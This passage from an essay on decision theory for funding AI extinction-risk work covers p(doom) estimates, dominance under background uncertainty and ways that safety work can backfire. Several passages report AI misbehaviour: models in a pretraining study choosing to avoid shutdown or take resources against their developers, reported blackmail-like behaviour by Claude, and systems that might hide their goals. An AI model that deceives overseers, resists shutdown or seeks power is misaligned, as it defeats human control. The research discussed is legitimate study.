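| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Below 0.01% | Below 10^-10 | Above 2.8×10^12 | One person's judgment |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% | 3.8×10^-9 | 7×10^10 | Comes from a 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | About 3% by 2100 | 3×10^-8 | 9×10^9 | Forecasters can't lose points if everyone dies |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | About 10% by 2100 | 10^-7 | 2.8×10^9 | One person's judgment, from 2020 |
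| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | 1–2.5×10^-7 | 1.1–2.8×10^9 | Remarks in interviews |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% | 5×10^-7 | 5.5×10^8 | One person's judgment |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | Above 95% | Above 9.5×10^-7 | Below 2.9×10^8 | One person's judgment |

Only the two highest estimates pass with the narrow background, but all except LeCun's pass with the middle one. If $100 billion would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the IQRs needed would be 100 times as large, and the superforecasters' estimate would also fail with the middle background.

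Most of the individual figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of powerful AI. The people on it don't all have the same outcome or deadline in mind. Growiec and Prettner make no prediction of their own because the uncertainty is so great.

They do show how easily a moderate-looking number can arise from ignorance. In their model, AI causes a catastrophe if three things happen: AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives, it takes over important decisions, and its goals either conflict with human flourishing from the start or come to conflict with it later, with no way to correct them. The formula is

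risk = arrival × takeover × [misaligned + (1 − misaligned) × uncorrectable]

Someone who knows nothing about these steps might give each a probability of 50%. The risk would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 19%, close to the 20% that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has given. A 20% estimate may therefore reflect very little evidence.

The formula also implies that the size of the risk is a poor guide to the value of a grant. Suppose AI alignment research lowers the probability of initial misalignment by one percentage point and changes nothing else. The total risk falls by

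arrival × takeover × (1 − uncorrectable)

percentage points. Growiec and Prettner offer illustrative inputs that reproduce the various experts' totals, though they warn that the experts themselves did not choose these inputs. In the version that matches Elon Musk's estimate of 10–20%, the research lowers the total risk by 0.72 percentage points. In the version that matches the estimate of more than 80% by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, it lowers the total by only 0.09, because an AI system that starts out aligned will probably go wrong later anyway. A pessimist can therefore have less reason than an optimist to fund a particular kind of research.

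Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They argue mainly that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to eliminate even a small risk of extinction. That shows how valuable reducing the risk would be, but a funder also has to know whether a particular project would reduce it.

### Reasons to choose a lower estimate

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges one of the main reasons for thinking the risk is high, though he does not estimate it numerically. He criticizes the argument that AI systems with many different goals will seek power, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal, and that some of them will disempower humanity along the way.

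Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support the prediction of catastrophe, the argument has to show that AI systems will care so little about the harm that they will accept humanity's permanent disempowerment in order to gain power.

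Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, but he argues that it could be minor. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The recorded failures also tend to involve simple systems, such as an agent that was supposed to reduce the number of visibly dry tomato plants and put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Thorstad contrasts these systems with language models, which understand instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why.

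That answer is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would act. A model can describe the right choice in a hypothetical case and act differently when it has real power, and Thorstad mentions the concern that a dangerous system would have a reason to hide its goals. His stronger argument is that neither the informal arguments nor a leading set of mathematical theorems about power-seeking establishes the extreme claim that the prediction depends on. An unproven claim may still be true, though, so his criticism supports lowering the probability, but not to near zero.

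Under dominance, the funder can't offset this kind of doubt by assuming a larger future. Suppose a grant would lower extinction risk by 10^-7 if the power-seeking argument were sound, and do nothing otherwise. A funder who gives the argument a 10% chance of being sound should use a p of 10^-8, which raises the required IQR from 2.8×10^9 to 2.8×10^10. The middle background is still wide enough, but the narrow one is not. The funder should not apply the same discount to the superforecasters' 0.38%, because that figure probably already reflects similar doubts.

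### Tarsney's deliberately low estimate

Tarsney avoids the need for a p(doom) estimate by asking what humanity could achieve if it did nothing else. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calculates a lower bound in three steps:

1. If humanity devoted all its time and resources for the next thousand years to surviving that period, it could surely raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point.
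2. A million dollars buys about two parts in a trillion of those resources.
3. If every unit of resources contributes equally, $1 million raises the chance of survival by 0.01 × 2×10^-12, or 2×10^-14.

At that rate, reducing the risk by one percentage point would cost $5×10^17, or $500 trillion a year for a thousand years.

Tarsney considers this far too pessimistic. The world has devoted very little to preventing existential catastrophes, so the best opportunities should still be available. Money spent now can also prevent disasters at any time in the next thousand years, including those that would happen before later money could help. He thinks these points could justify raising the estimate by several orders of magnitude. The effects in the AI table are at least a thousand times as large, unless someone puts the risk far below LeCun's upper limit.

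Taken at face value, Tarsney's probability of 2×10^-14 sets a high bar for the grant. If preventing a catastrophe would save 10^16 lives, the grant would save 200 lives in expectation, the same number as the bednets. Even a risk-neutral funder would have no reason to prefer the grant unless preventing the catastrophe would save more than 10^16 lives.

Dominance also requires a background with an IQR of about 10^16, and uncertainty about life on Earth probably isn't that wide. Past mammals give an IQR of only about 10^15, even if each counts as one-fiftieth of a human and the funder's estimate of their average welfare has an IQR of 0.1 life equivalents. Uncertainty about distant civilizations could make up the difference, but only for a funder who is nearly certain that they exist. If the funder uses the middle background for a universe where Earth is alone and the wide one otherwise, dominance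 requires the probability that Earth is alone to be below about one in 14,000 and the future to be much larger than 10^20 lives.

### Tarsney's verdict on existential risk

In 2019, Tarsney thought background uncertainty left the matter unresolved. He judged that, for someone who cares about total welfare, the line between ordinary and minuscule probabilities was probably no higher than 10^-9 and might be considerably lower. He thought probabilities such as 2×10^-14 were close enough to that line that further analysis could put them on either side.

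The version of the paper that *Synthese* accepted is slightly more favorable to existential-risk work. In it, Tarsney concludes that our background uncertainty is probably great enough to require such work whenever it has the highest expected value. He adds that this conclusion is not very robust, because other reasonable probability estimates could reverse it. He calls choices like the one between cash transfers and pandemic research borderline.

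The case that a funder is required to make the grant is stronger when p is 10^-8 or 10^-7. A funder who counts past animals, or who thinks life elsewhere is fairly likely, will usually have background uncertainty wide enough for those probabilities. At 2×10^-14, whether the grant is required depends on what the funder believes about life in other galaxies.

Some people will find it hard to accept that a one-in-a-billion chance of success could ever make a grant compulsory. Tarsney replies that the reasons for avoiding dominated options are much stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities, so if the two conflict, we have found a good argument for taking the long shot. This reply is convincing about dominance itself, but a funder who can't accept the result still has reason to re-examine the other premises, particularly the assumption that background value is independent of the choice.

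### What failing the test means

A grant that fails the test may still be a good choice, because failing means only that it does not dominate the safe option. Usually the safe option does not dominate the grant either, and under Tarsney's permissive theory the funder may then choose either one. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Christian Tarsney on future bias and a possible solution to moral fanaticism*, he calls the theory "weird and crazy" but attractive.

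We can calculate how much freedom this leaves. For a Laplace background, saving s lives dominates the grant only if p is below

(e^(s/λ) − 1) / (e^(a/λ) − 1)

Suppose the grant has probability p of saving the 8.2 billion people alive today, while bednets would certainly save 200. With the narrow background, bednets dominate if p is below about 3×10^-12, and the grant dominates if p is above 2.8×10^-7. Between those values, the funder may choose either. With the middle background, the thresholds are 2.43×10^-8 and 2.45×10^-8, so there is almost no range in which the funder may choose either.

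If the future is much larger than the background, bednets practically never dominate, because only the grant has a real chance of making the world extremely valuable. A funder who likes long shots may then choose the grant even when its expected value is lower. With the narrow background and 10^16 lives at stake, a grant with a p of 10^-15 saves only 10 lives in expectation, but choosing it over saving 200 lives for certain would not violate dominance.

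The interview also describes a case in which background uncertainty can't help, because one person's choice determines everything that will ever exist. The person can guarantee a trillion happy people or take a gamble. The gamble has a one in 10^100 chance of creating any finite number of happy people the person picks, and otherwise creates a trillion people who suffer terribly. Since there is no background, dominance permits the safe option however large that number is.

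Funders who accept more than the dominance principle will often have less freedom. Someone who maximizes expected value still has to choose the grant if its expected value is higher. Someone with a definite utility function, or a definite version of Buchak's formula, has to choose the option it ranks higher. If the grant fails the test, these funders' choices depend on their own attitudes to risk, so a cautious foundation can fund bednets and an adventurous one can fund AI alignment research without either violating the dominance principle.

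## When the project might also do great harm

Every threshold in the previous section assumes that a failed grant changes nothing, so the only loss from choosing Tarsney's long shot at preventing a catastrophe is the lives that the money could have saved for certain. That assumption is optimistic for extinction-risk work. AI safety research might speed up the development of dangerous systems, and a campaign might push governments toward worse policies. Even a project that does prevent extinction might preserve a future with more suffering than happiness.

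### How AI safety work can backfire

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded GiveWell and now works at the AI company Anthropic, says that even alignment research, which seems clearly good, could do harm. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he gives the example of a new way to detect scheming AI systems. It could draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or give developers a false sense of security. If it works well, a small group might use it to control powerful AI and seize power.

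Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, thinks such a project will most likely have no effect. If it does have one, he puts the odds that it helps over the next few decades at around 60 to 40. Karnofsky thinks the odds are worse than 51 to 49 for people who want to improve the next several billion years. Both figures are subjective estimates. Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important cause to work on, but not by orders of magnitude, because it is so hard to know whether a project helps or harms.

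*Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety* uses remarks by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner to illustrate a particular difficulty in policy work. Some people who fear losing control of AI would like only a few companies to develop it, since a few companies can coordinate and are easier to regulate. But this would leave a very powerful technology in very few hands, which Toner thinks has usually gone badly. Wiblin adds that well-informed people's estimates of a catastrophic loss of control run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Two funders at opposite ends of that range could agree about what a policy would do and still disagree about whether it makes the world safer.

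Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues in the same collection that company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while they can see serious problems with it. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems that leaders don't notice or understand. This argument depends on leaders waiting. If they would release the system anyway, fixing a visible problem simply makes the system less dangerous.

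*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* argues more generally from three assumptions: AI systems will inevitably fail, failures do more harm when the system is more powerful, and safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. On these assumptions, safety work does more harm than good in expectation. The paper considers three kinds of reply and finds difficulties with each. But the argument depends mostly on failure being inevitable. If a safety measure has a reasonable chance of preventing the failure altogether, that benefit can outweigh the extra harm from a later failure.

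Safety work could backfire if language models learn to deceive people and seek power from text warning that AI systems might do so. There is some experimental evidence for this. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources at the expense of what the developers wanted. The table shows how often each model chose that action before it had any training as an assistant.

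| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios covered by the added text | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories and articles about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI clearly helped, but the filter also removed science fiction and much other writing about AI, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from safety research. Fiction may matter a good deal, since Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reports that Anthropic blames fictional stories online for blackmail-like behavior by its chatbot.

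Whether the extra text about misbehaving AI did lasting harm depended on the training method. After all the models had received the same assistant training, the one trained on this text misbehaved less often than the one trained on ordinary text, but Tice and colleagues found that the harm persisted with other training methods. The best remedy was to add documents about well-behaved AI. These made up only about 1% of the training data and lowered average performance on standard tests by at most four percentage points. A developer can therefore counteract this effect without anyone having to stop publishing warnings.

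Critics also worry that safety-minded people who join AI companies help those companies race. Karnofsky replies that if everyone who shares his concerns stayed away from AI companies, the remaining companies would race anyway. He expects that progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off on balance. He is not a neutral judge, since his wife cofounded Anthropic and he has a large financial stake in it.

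Wiblin responds to Karnofsky's pessimism by arguing that doubling all the work on AI safety would surely be more than 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agrees, because some of the luck averages out over more projects. If 10,000 independent projects of equal size each had a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing harm, the helpful ones would have about a 98% chance of outnumbering the harmful ones. But mistakes that the projects share don't average out. For example, if alignment research in general makes developers overconfident, more of it could make them more overconfident.

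The safe option has unpredictable long-run effects too. Karnofsky notes that someone who judges bednets by their effects on all future generations will also end up close to 50/50 on whether they do good or harm. *Quotes* expresses doubt that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to say whether a project against AI risk is good or bad in expectation. A funder who shares that doubt can't rely on dominance either, because it also requires probabilities for the good and bad results.

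### When backfiring means extinction

If a project might cause the same kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent, we can subtract the probability that it causes one from the probability that it prevents one. Suppose a grant prevents extinction with probability p and causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened with probability q. If the future at stake is equally valuable in both cases, the grant only changes humanity's chance of survival, raising it by p − q. As long as survival is good and p is larger than q, the grant dominates doing nothing, even with no background uncertainty.

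To dominate a benefit that is certain, the grant has to pass roughly the same test as before, with p − q in place of p. The table gives original calculations for a $1 million grant with a 1 in 10 million chance of making any difference to whether humanity survives. They assume that the alternative is saving 200 lives and that the future is large.

| Odds that an effect is good rather than bad | Net reduction in risk | IQR needed |
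|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 10^-7 | 2.8×10^9 |
| 60 to 40 | 2×10^-8 | 1.4×10^10 |
| 51 to 49 | 2×10^-9 | 1.4×10^11 |
| 50.01 to 49.99 | 2×10^-11 | 1.4×10^13 |

With the middle background (an IQR of 10^12), the grant passes even at 51 to 49. But Karnofsky also describes the odds as 50% plus some tiny amount, and the grant fails if that amount is as small as in the last row.

Many of the mechanisms above fit this pattern. False confidence, faster AI progress and models that learn bad behavior from warnings could all make AI more likely to kill everyone. The subtraction is less reliable if the project tends to cause catastrophes when humanity would otherwise have had an especially good future, because a failure then does more harm than a success does good. The subtraction also doesn't cover outcomes worse than extinction, such as a cruel dictatorship that lasts for millions of years.

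### When the harm is worse than extinction

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) discusses futures with severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Survival makes such a future possible in a way that extinction by itself does not, because a surviving civilization might be able to create vast numbers of new beings.

Knutsson argues that it is especially hard to justify exposing people to extreme suffering, without their consent, to give someone else a benefit that doesn't relieve anything bad. A driver may be justified in putting pedestrians at slightly higher risk to get a badly injured person to the hospital, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense. He concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce the risk of large-scale suffering, or at least don't increase it.

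His argument draws on the ethics of imposing risks, and he doubts that positive value exists. A funder who cares about total value and thinks happy lives are good can reject both, but still needs to estimate the probability that survival will turn out badly.

Suppose extinction would be worth zero and, if it is prevented, the future would be worth either a or −a life equivalents. Let p be the probability that the grant prevents extinction and the future is good, and q the probability that it prevents extinction and the future is bad. Compared with doing nothing, the grant gains a with probability p and loses a with probability q.

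The test is the same as for Tarsney's gamble with two lives to gain and one to lose, except that the strips just below and just above each level of total value are now both a wide. The grant improves the chance of reaching a level if

p × (chance that the background is in the strip below) > q × (chance that it is in the strip above)

In the lower half of a Laplace distribution with scale λ, the density rises by a factor of e^(a/λ) over a distance of a, so the upper strip is e^(a/λ) times as likely as the lower one. At higher levels, the comparison is more favorable to the grant. The grant therefore dominates doing nothing if, and only if,

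p/q ≥ e^(a/λ)

The riskiness index gives the same answer. For this gamble, the equation that defines the riskiness R is

p × e^(−a/R) + q × e^(a/R) + (1 − p − q) = 1

The solution is R = a/ln(p/q). *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* proves that accepting the gamble is dominant if R is no larger than the exponential size of the background, which is λ for a Laplace distribution. Rearranging R ≤ λ gives the condition above.

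This condition doesn't depend on how likely the grant is to work. If a future saved from extinction has a 90% chance of being good, p/q is 9 whether the grant lowers extinction risk by one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Spending more money therefore can't help a grant meet the condition.

### Why the tails now matter

The table shows the odds of gain to loss that the project needs. These figures are again original calculations. The Cauchy background in the last column has the same IQR as the Laplace background.

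| Size of the possible gain or loss | Odds needed, Laplace background | Odds needed, Cauchy background |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of λ | 1.1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| λ | 2.7 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 10λ | 22,000 to 1 | 61 to 1 |
| 100λ | 3×10^43 to 1 | 800 to 1 |

When the stakes are small compared with the background, the two distributions give similar odds. As the stakes get larger, the odds grow exponentially for the Laplace background, but only in rough proportion to *a* for the Cauchy.

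The reason is clearest at a total value about a below the center of the background distribution. If a is large, a loss pushes total value below this level for almost any background in the central part of the distribution. A gain lifts total value above this level only if the background is between a and 2a below the center. The chance of such a bad background shrinks exponentially as a grows under a Laplace distribution, but only in proportion to 1/a under a Cauchy distribution.

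The shape of the background distribution's tails hardly mattered for a long shot that at worst does nothing. Replacing a Laplace background with a Cauchy one of the same IQR raised the threshold by only about 5%. Dominance depended on how fast the density changes over the few hundred lives that the safe option would save. If the project might lose a whole future, dominance depends on how fast the density changes over a range as large as that future's value.

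The arguments for heavy tails therefore matter much more to the funder, though they don't all have to be correct. If the funder gives 99% credence to the Laplace background and 1% to the Cauchy, the odds needed when a is 100λ fall from 3×10^43 to about 85,000 to 1. If the background inherits the still heavier tail of the astronomer's prior in both directions, then once the stakes are large enough, making them 1,000 times larger multiplies the odds needed by only about 100.

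But even these lower odds are hard to meet. Odds of 800 to 1 would require a funder to be 99.9% confident that a surviving civilization would be good rather than equally bad.

### A future larger than the background

The next table applies the condition to the three illustrative backgrounds, using Bostrom's low estimate of 10^16 future lives. Those lives might go very well or equally badly.

| Background | Odds needed, Laplace | Odds needed, Cauchy |
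|---|---|---|
| Narrow (IQR 10^9) | About 10^6,000,000 to 1 | 130 million to 1 |
| Middle (IQR 10^12) | About 10^6,000 to 1 | 120,000 to 1 |
| Wide (IQR 10^20) | 1.0001 to 1 | 1.0002 to 1 |

Any noticeable advantage is enough with the wide background, but no realistic degree of confidence about the future is enough with the middle one, even if the tails are heavy. If the future might instead contain 10^52 lives, realistic confidence is not enough with the wide background either, since the odds needed are above 10^33 to 1 even in the Cauchy case.

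As with one-sided long shots, even a small chance that Earth is alone greatly reduces the effect of the wide background. If the funder gives that possibility a 1% chance and uses the middle background for it, with Laplace distributions for both backgrounds, the odds needed rise from 1.0001:1 to about 150:1. A 40% chance raises them to about 10,000:1. In an Earth-only universe, a terrible human future would make the total far worse than it could otherwise plausibly be, and the uncertainty about other galaxies is not enough to hide that difference.

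This also limits how far background uncertainty can answer Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction. He assumes that the happy future is 100 times as likely as an equally extreme miserable one. With a Laplace background, funding the charity that reduces extinction risk would dominate doing nothing if the background's IQR were at least about 3×10^18 years of very happy life. With a narrower background, his cautious funder can still prefer extinction without violating dominance.

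If the future is larger than the background and could be terrible, then, caution about the world is a legitimate reason to refuse the grant, and the funder's own attitude to risk decides the matter. How much that attitude matters is clear from a grant with a 1 in 10 million chance of gaining a, when everything else is certain:

- A risk-neutral funder accepts any odds better than 1 to 1.
- A funder who gives a loss twice the weight of an equal gain needs odds better than 2 to 1.
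- A funder who uses Buchak's formula with an exponent of 1.5 needs about 4,700 to 1.

Buchak's formula requires such high odds because it reduces the weight of a tiny chance of a gain by a factor of thousands, but increases the weight of a tiny chance of a loss by 50%.

### Small and large chances of backfiring

Two projects with the same expected value can differ greatly in how much background uncertainty they need. For example, a careful project might rarely do anything, while a bold one is about ten times as likely to help, but almost as likely to do harm as to help. For both projects, the harm is a loss of *a* relative to how the world would otherwise have been.

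| | Careful project | Bold project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of gaining a | 1.01×10^-8 | 10×10^-8 |
| Chance of losing a | 0.01×10^-8 | 9×10^-8 |
| Expected gain | 10^-8 × a | 10^-8 × a |
| Odds of gain to loss | 101 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| IQR needed, Laplace background | 0.3a | 13a |
| IQR needed, Cauchy background | 0.09a | 19a |

The careful project can dominate doing nothing even if the background is somewhat smaller than the future at stake, but the bold project can do so only if the background is many times larger. Heavy tails make dominance easier for the careful project and slightly harder for the bold one, because the Cauchy density changes more slowly far out but faster near the middle.

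The two projects have equal expected value, so no independent background can make either one dominate the other. A risk-neutral funder is indifferent between them, while a funder who is cautious about the world has a reason to choose the careful one. That reason weakens as the background widens, and if the background's IQR is thousands of times larger than a, it will rarely justify giving up a noticeable amount of expected value.

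When the background is smaller than the future, a cautious funder may do better to look for projects that are unlikely to make the future worse, rather than for a larger reduction in extinction risk. Knutsson suggests moral improvement and helping victims of war in ways that also prevent further conflict. Wars could contribute both to extinction and to terrible futures, so preventing them could raise the chance of a gain while lowering the chance of a loss.

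Technical projects can differ in the same way. Karnofsky compares protecting AI models from theft with protecting them from sabotage. If three of ten companies with similar models prevent theft, the world gains little, because an attacker can steal from one of the other seven, but if three prevent sabotage, the world has three AI systems it can trust. Preventing sabotage could still backfire by reducing the fear of it, which some researchers hope will discourage the United States and China from racing to build superintelligence. Karnofsky answers that frightened governments might race anyway, in which case better protection would still help.

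## When the rest of the world is correlated with the choice

The thresholds in the last two sections all depend on Premise 3, that background value is independent of which option the funder picks and of how much value that option turns out to add. The theorem in *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* also assumes independence.

The dominance calculations multiply the chance of winning by the chance that the background is just short of a given level. This is valid only if winning is independent of the background. If wins tend to happen when the world is already good, most of the gains come when a cautious funder needs them least, and most of the losses make a bad world worse.

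### What humanity shares with distant galaxies

The largest background estimates came from multiplying a huge number of lives by uncertainty about their average value. Some of that uncertainty is local, such as how harsh conditions are on a particular planet, but some is about what makes any life worth living, which also applies to humanity's future.

Michael St. Jules objects that too little background value is independent of the choice for Tarsney's argument to work. Nobody knows which minds are conscious, how the value of an experience depends on the size of the brain that has it, or whether average welfare across the universe is positive, and the answers affect almost everything of value. If lives elsewhere are generally horrible, we should worry more that our descendants' lives will be horrible too. St. Jules suggests simulating the correlated choice directly instead of relying on dominance.

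Empirical facts can have the same effect. If AI is very hard to align, it is probably hard for every civilization that builds it. Fewer civilizations would then survive, and an alignment grant on Earth would be more likely to fail.

Some of the uncertainty is still independent of the choice. If we measure value in happy human lives, learning how much a mouse counts changes the value of past mammals but not the value of saving people. A funder may also be unsure about wild mammals' welfare because so many of them die young, and that uncertainty has little bearing on the value of human lives. The objection therefore applies only partly to the middle background (an IQR of 10^12, from past mammals). It applies more strongly if humanity's future will contain vast numbers of animals or digital minds, because their value may depend on the same unknown facts about consciousness.

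### Good everywhere or bad everywhere

Suppose there is a 60% chance that lives like ours are good, both here and elsewhere, and a 40% chance that they are bad. A project that saves humanity adds *a* life equivalents in the first case and subtracts *a* in the second. Its expected value is 0.6*a* − 0.4*a* = 0.2*a*, so a risk-neutral funder accepts it.

A funder with world-level risk aversion cares more about changes when the world as a whole is bad, much as $100 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If this funder gives changes in a bad world twice the weight, the project's score is 0.6a − 0.8a = −0.2a, so the funder rejects it.

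The extra weight leads to rejection only because the two futures are so closely linked. Let *m* be the probability that lives elsewhere match ours, so that both are good or both are bad. If humanity's future is good, a change to it has an average weight of 2 − m. If humanity's future is bad, the average weight is 1 + m. The project's score is then

0.6(2 − m)a − 0.4(1 + m)a = (0.8 − m)a

| Chance that lives elsewhere match ours | Score of the project |
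|---|---|
| 100% | −0.2a |
| 80% | 0 |
| 50% (independent) | 0.3a |
| 0% (always opposite) | 0.8a |

If the project's outcome is independent of the rest of the world, gains and losses have the same average weight, so caution doesn't change the decision. The funder rejects the project only if the chance of a match is above 80%. A funder who gives changes in a bad world ten times the weight rejects it above 62%, and no amount of extra weight leads to rejection below 60%. In this simple model, a weak correlation therefore doesn't justify rejecting the project.

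The example also creates a problem for bednets. If lives like ours might be bad, saving 200 people is a gamble of the same kind, and the funder with double weights who is sure of a match should prefer doing nothing. A project that relieves suffering without adding lives is good whether lives like ours are good or bad, so it is a safer choice for this funder than bednets or extinction-risk work.

### How much correlation dominance can survive

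In the previous section, a grant that might gain or lose *a* dominated doing nothing if the odds of gain to loss were at least e^(a/λ) to 1, where λ is the scale of a Laplace background. Now suppose that a shared fact determines whether saving humanity is a gain or a loss, and also shifts the background. Let D be the distance between the centers of the two possible backgrounds, with the better one occurring when humanity's future is good. Let λ be the scale of the uncertainty that remains once we know the shared fact. The condition becomes

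p/q ≥ e^((a + D)/λ)

Here p is the probability of a gain and q the probability of a loss. The distance D raises the odds needed just as a larger *a* would.

The table gives original calculations for a future that is small compared with the background. The IQR is that of the remaining, independent uncertainty.

| Distance D between the backgrounds | Odds needed, Laplace | Odds needed, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
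| One tenth of the IQR | 1.15 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Equal to the IQR | 4 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 3 times the IQR | 64 to 1 | 38 to 1 |
| 10 times the IQR | 1 million to 1 | 400 to 1 |

A 60% chance that humanity's future is good gives odds of only 1.5 to 1. With Laplace uncertainty, D then has to be less than about 0.29 times the IQR.

The wide background has 10^20 lives in distant civilizations and an IQR of 10^20 life equivalents. If the shared fact changes the average value of those lives by 0.1, D is 10^19 and the independent part must have an IQR of about 3.4×10^19, which is plausible. But if the shared fact changes the average from 0.5 to −0.5, the independent part must have an IQR of about 3.4×10^20, which is wider than the IQR assumed for the whole background.

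Adding more civilizations doesn't solve the problem, because it also increases D. Uncertainty about how many there are doesn't solve it either. Suppose that lives elsewhere are always good if ours are good and always bad if ours are bad. When humanity's future is good, the background is positive however many civilizations exist, so there is never a negative total for saving humanity to raise. When humanity's future is bad, saving humanity can make a negative total worse. The grant therefore can't dominate doing nothing, even if the chance of a good future is 99.9%.

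This weakens Tarsney's cosmological argument for heavy tails, which relies on the possibility that average welfare is negative. If average welfare depends mainly on facts that also apply to humanity, the tail is still heavy, but it no longer provides the independent uncertainty that dominance needs.

### When the project acts as insurance

So far, humanity's future has tended to be good when the rest of the world is good. *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026) formally defines this kind of link. One risk is "positively regression-dependent" on another if its expected value never falls as the other rises.

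The opposite correlation makes caution a reason to accept the project. If humanity's future is good exactly when lives elsewhere are bad, the project's gains come when the funder cares most about them. In the example with double weights, this raises the project's score to 0.8a, four times its expected value.

Even a project that does harm on average can be worth choosing. Suppose humanity's future has a 40% chance of being good, but is always good when lives elsewhere are bad. Saving humanity has an expected value of 0.4a − 0.6a = −0.2a, but the cautious funder gives it a score of 0.8a − 0.6a = 0.2a. Home insurance is similar, since the average customer pays more than they get back. *Optimal investment with insurable background risk and nonlinear portfolio allocation frictions* (2023) reports a general proof by the economists Tsetlin and Winkler that a risk-averse person may rightly take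 a project with zero or negative expected return if it is negatively correlated with their other risks.

Extinction-risk work could resemble insurance if, for example, most wild animals in the universe suffer and a surviving human civilization would relieve that suffering wherever it could reach. Survival would then do the most good when the parts of the universe beyond our reach are worst. But our descendants might instead spread wildlife to new planets.

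Insurance also appeals only to cautious funders. A project that helps in bad worlds and does harm in good ones can lower the chance of the very best totals, so it may not dominate doing nothing. A project with negative expected value can never dominate doing nothing.

### Taking one moral view at a time

A funder could try to restore independence by assuming each moral view they take seriously in turn and working out what dominance recommends under it. Once the funder assumes a particular view of what makes lives good, the remaining uncertainty about distant lives may be independent of the grant.

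This works if, under every view, the grant gives at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching each level of value. The overall chance of reaching a given level is the average of the chances under each view, weighted by the view's probability, so the grant's overall chance is also at least as good. The argument requires that value be measured on the same scale under every view, and that choosing the grant not be evidence for or against any of them.

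Agreement is most likely when the views differ on the size of the background but share the judgment that humanity's future is good. Suppose a funder gives a 10% chance to a view on which only humans count and the background has an IQR of 10^10, and a 90% chance to a view on which past mammals count too and the IQR is 10^12. Both backgrounds are Laplace distributions with the same center, and the alternative to the grant is saving 200 lives. If the future is large, the grant has to lower extinction risk by about 2.8×10^-8 on the first view and 2.8×10^-10 on the second, so a reduction of 10^-7 is enough on both.

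The views don't strictly have to agree. With a reduction of 10^-8, the grant fails on the first view but still dominates overall, because the threshold for the combined background is about 3×10^-9.

The method gives no answer in the case that worried St. Jules. If one moral view implies that humanity's future is good and another that it is bad, saving humanity may dominate doing nothing on the first view and be dominated by it on the second. The funder still has to decide how much weight to give each view's verdict. Weighting the verdicts by probability and stakes would give the risk-neutral answer, but this assumes risk neutrality about which moral view is true, an assumption a cautious funder can reject.

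### Other people who choose as the funder does

The other part of the independence assumption is that the choice gives no information about the background. Some philosophers deny this, because similar people elsewhere may be making similar choices.

Evidential decision theory ranks options by how good the world is likely to be, given that the person chooses each one. A choice therefore counts as evidence about what similar people will choose, even if it has no effect on them. Causal decision theory, the main alternative, ranks options only by what they would cause.

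Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that evidential decision theory makes even cautious people choose as if they were risk-neutral. The universe probably contains a vast number of decision-makers who resemble us and face similar choices. If a funder picks the risky option, that is evidence that many of them will pick it too. The funder should therefore compare many people taking the safe option with many people taking the risky one. If the results are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the option with higher expected value almost certainly does more good in total.

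One of Wilkinson's examples compares rescuing one drowning person for certain with a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 38. The gamble's expected value is about 1.03 lives. A single chooser whose utility is the square root of lives saved values it at only 0.03 lives, and so does one who uses Buchak's risk-weighted formula with r(p) = p². Wilkinson says both prefer the gamble when there are 1,000 repetitions. By direct calculation, the first starts to prefer it at about 350 repetitions and the second at about 16,500, so the number of similar choosers can matter a lot.

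Extinction-risk grants may need many more similar choosers, and those choosers have to be in other civilizations. Other funders on Earth are trying to prevent the same extinction, so their grants aren't independent repetitions. Suppose a grant has a 1 in 10 million chance of saving 8.2 billion people, and the alternative saves 200. With r(p) = p², the funder prefers the grant only if about 3 million civilizations contain someone making the same choice, with independent results. The wide background had only 1,000 civilizations. If each extinction would instead kill 10^16 people, a handful of civilizations would be enough.

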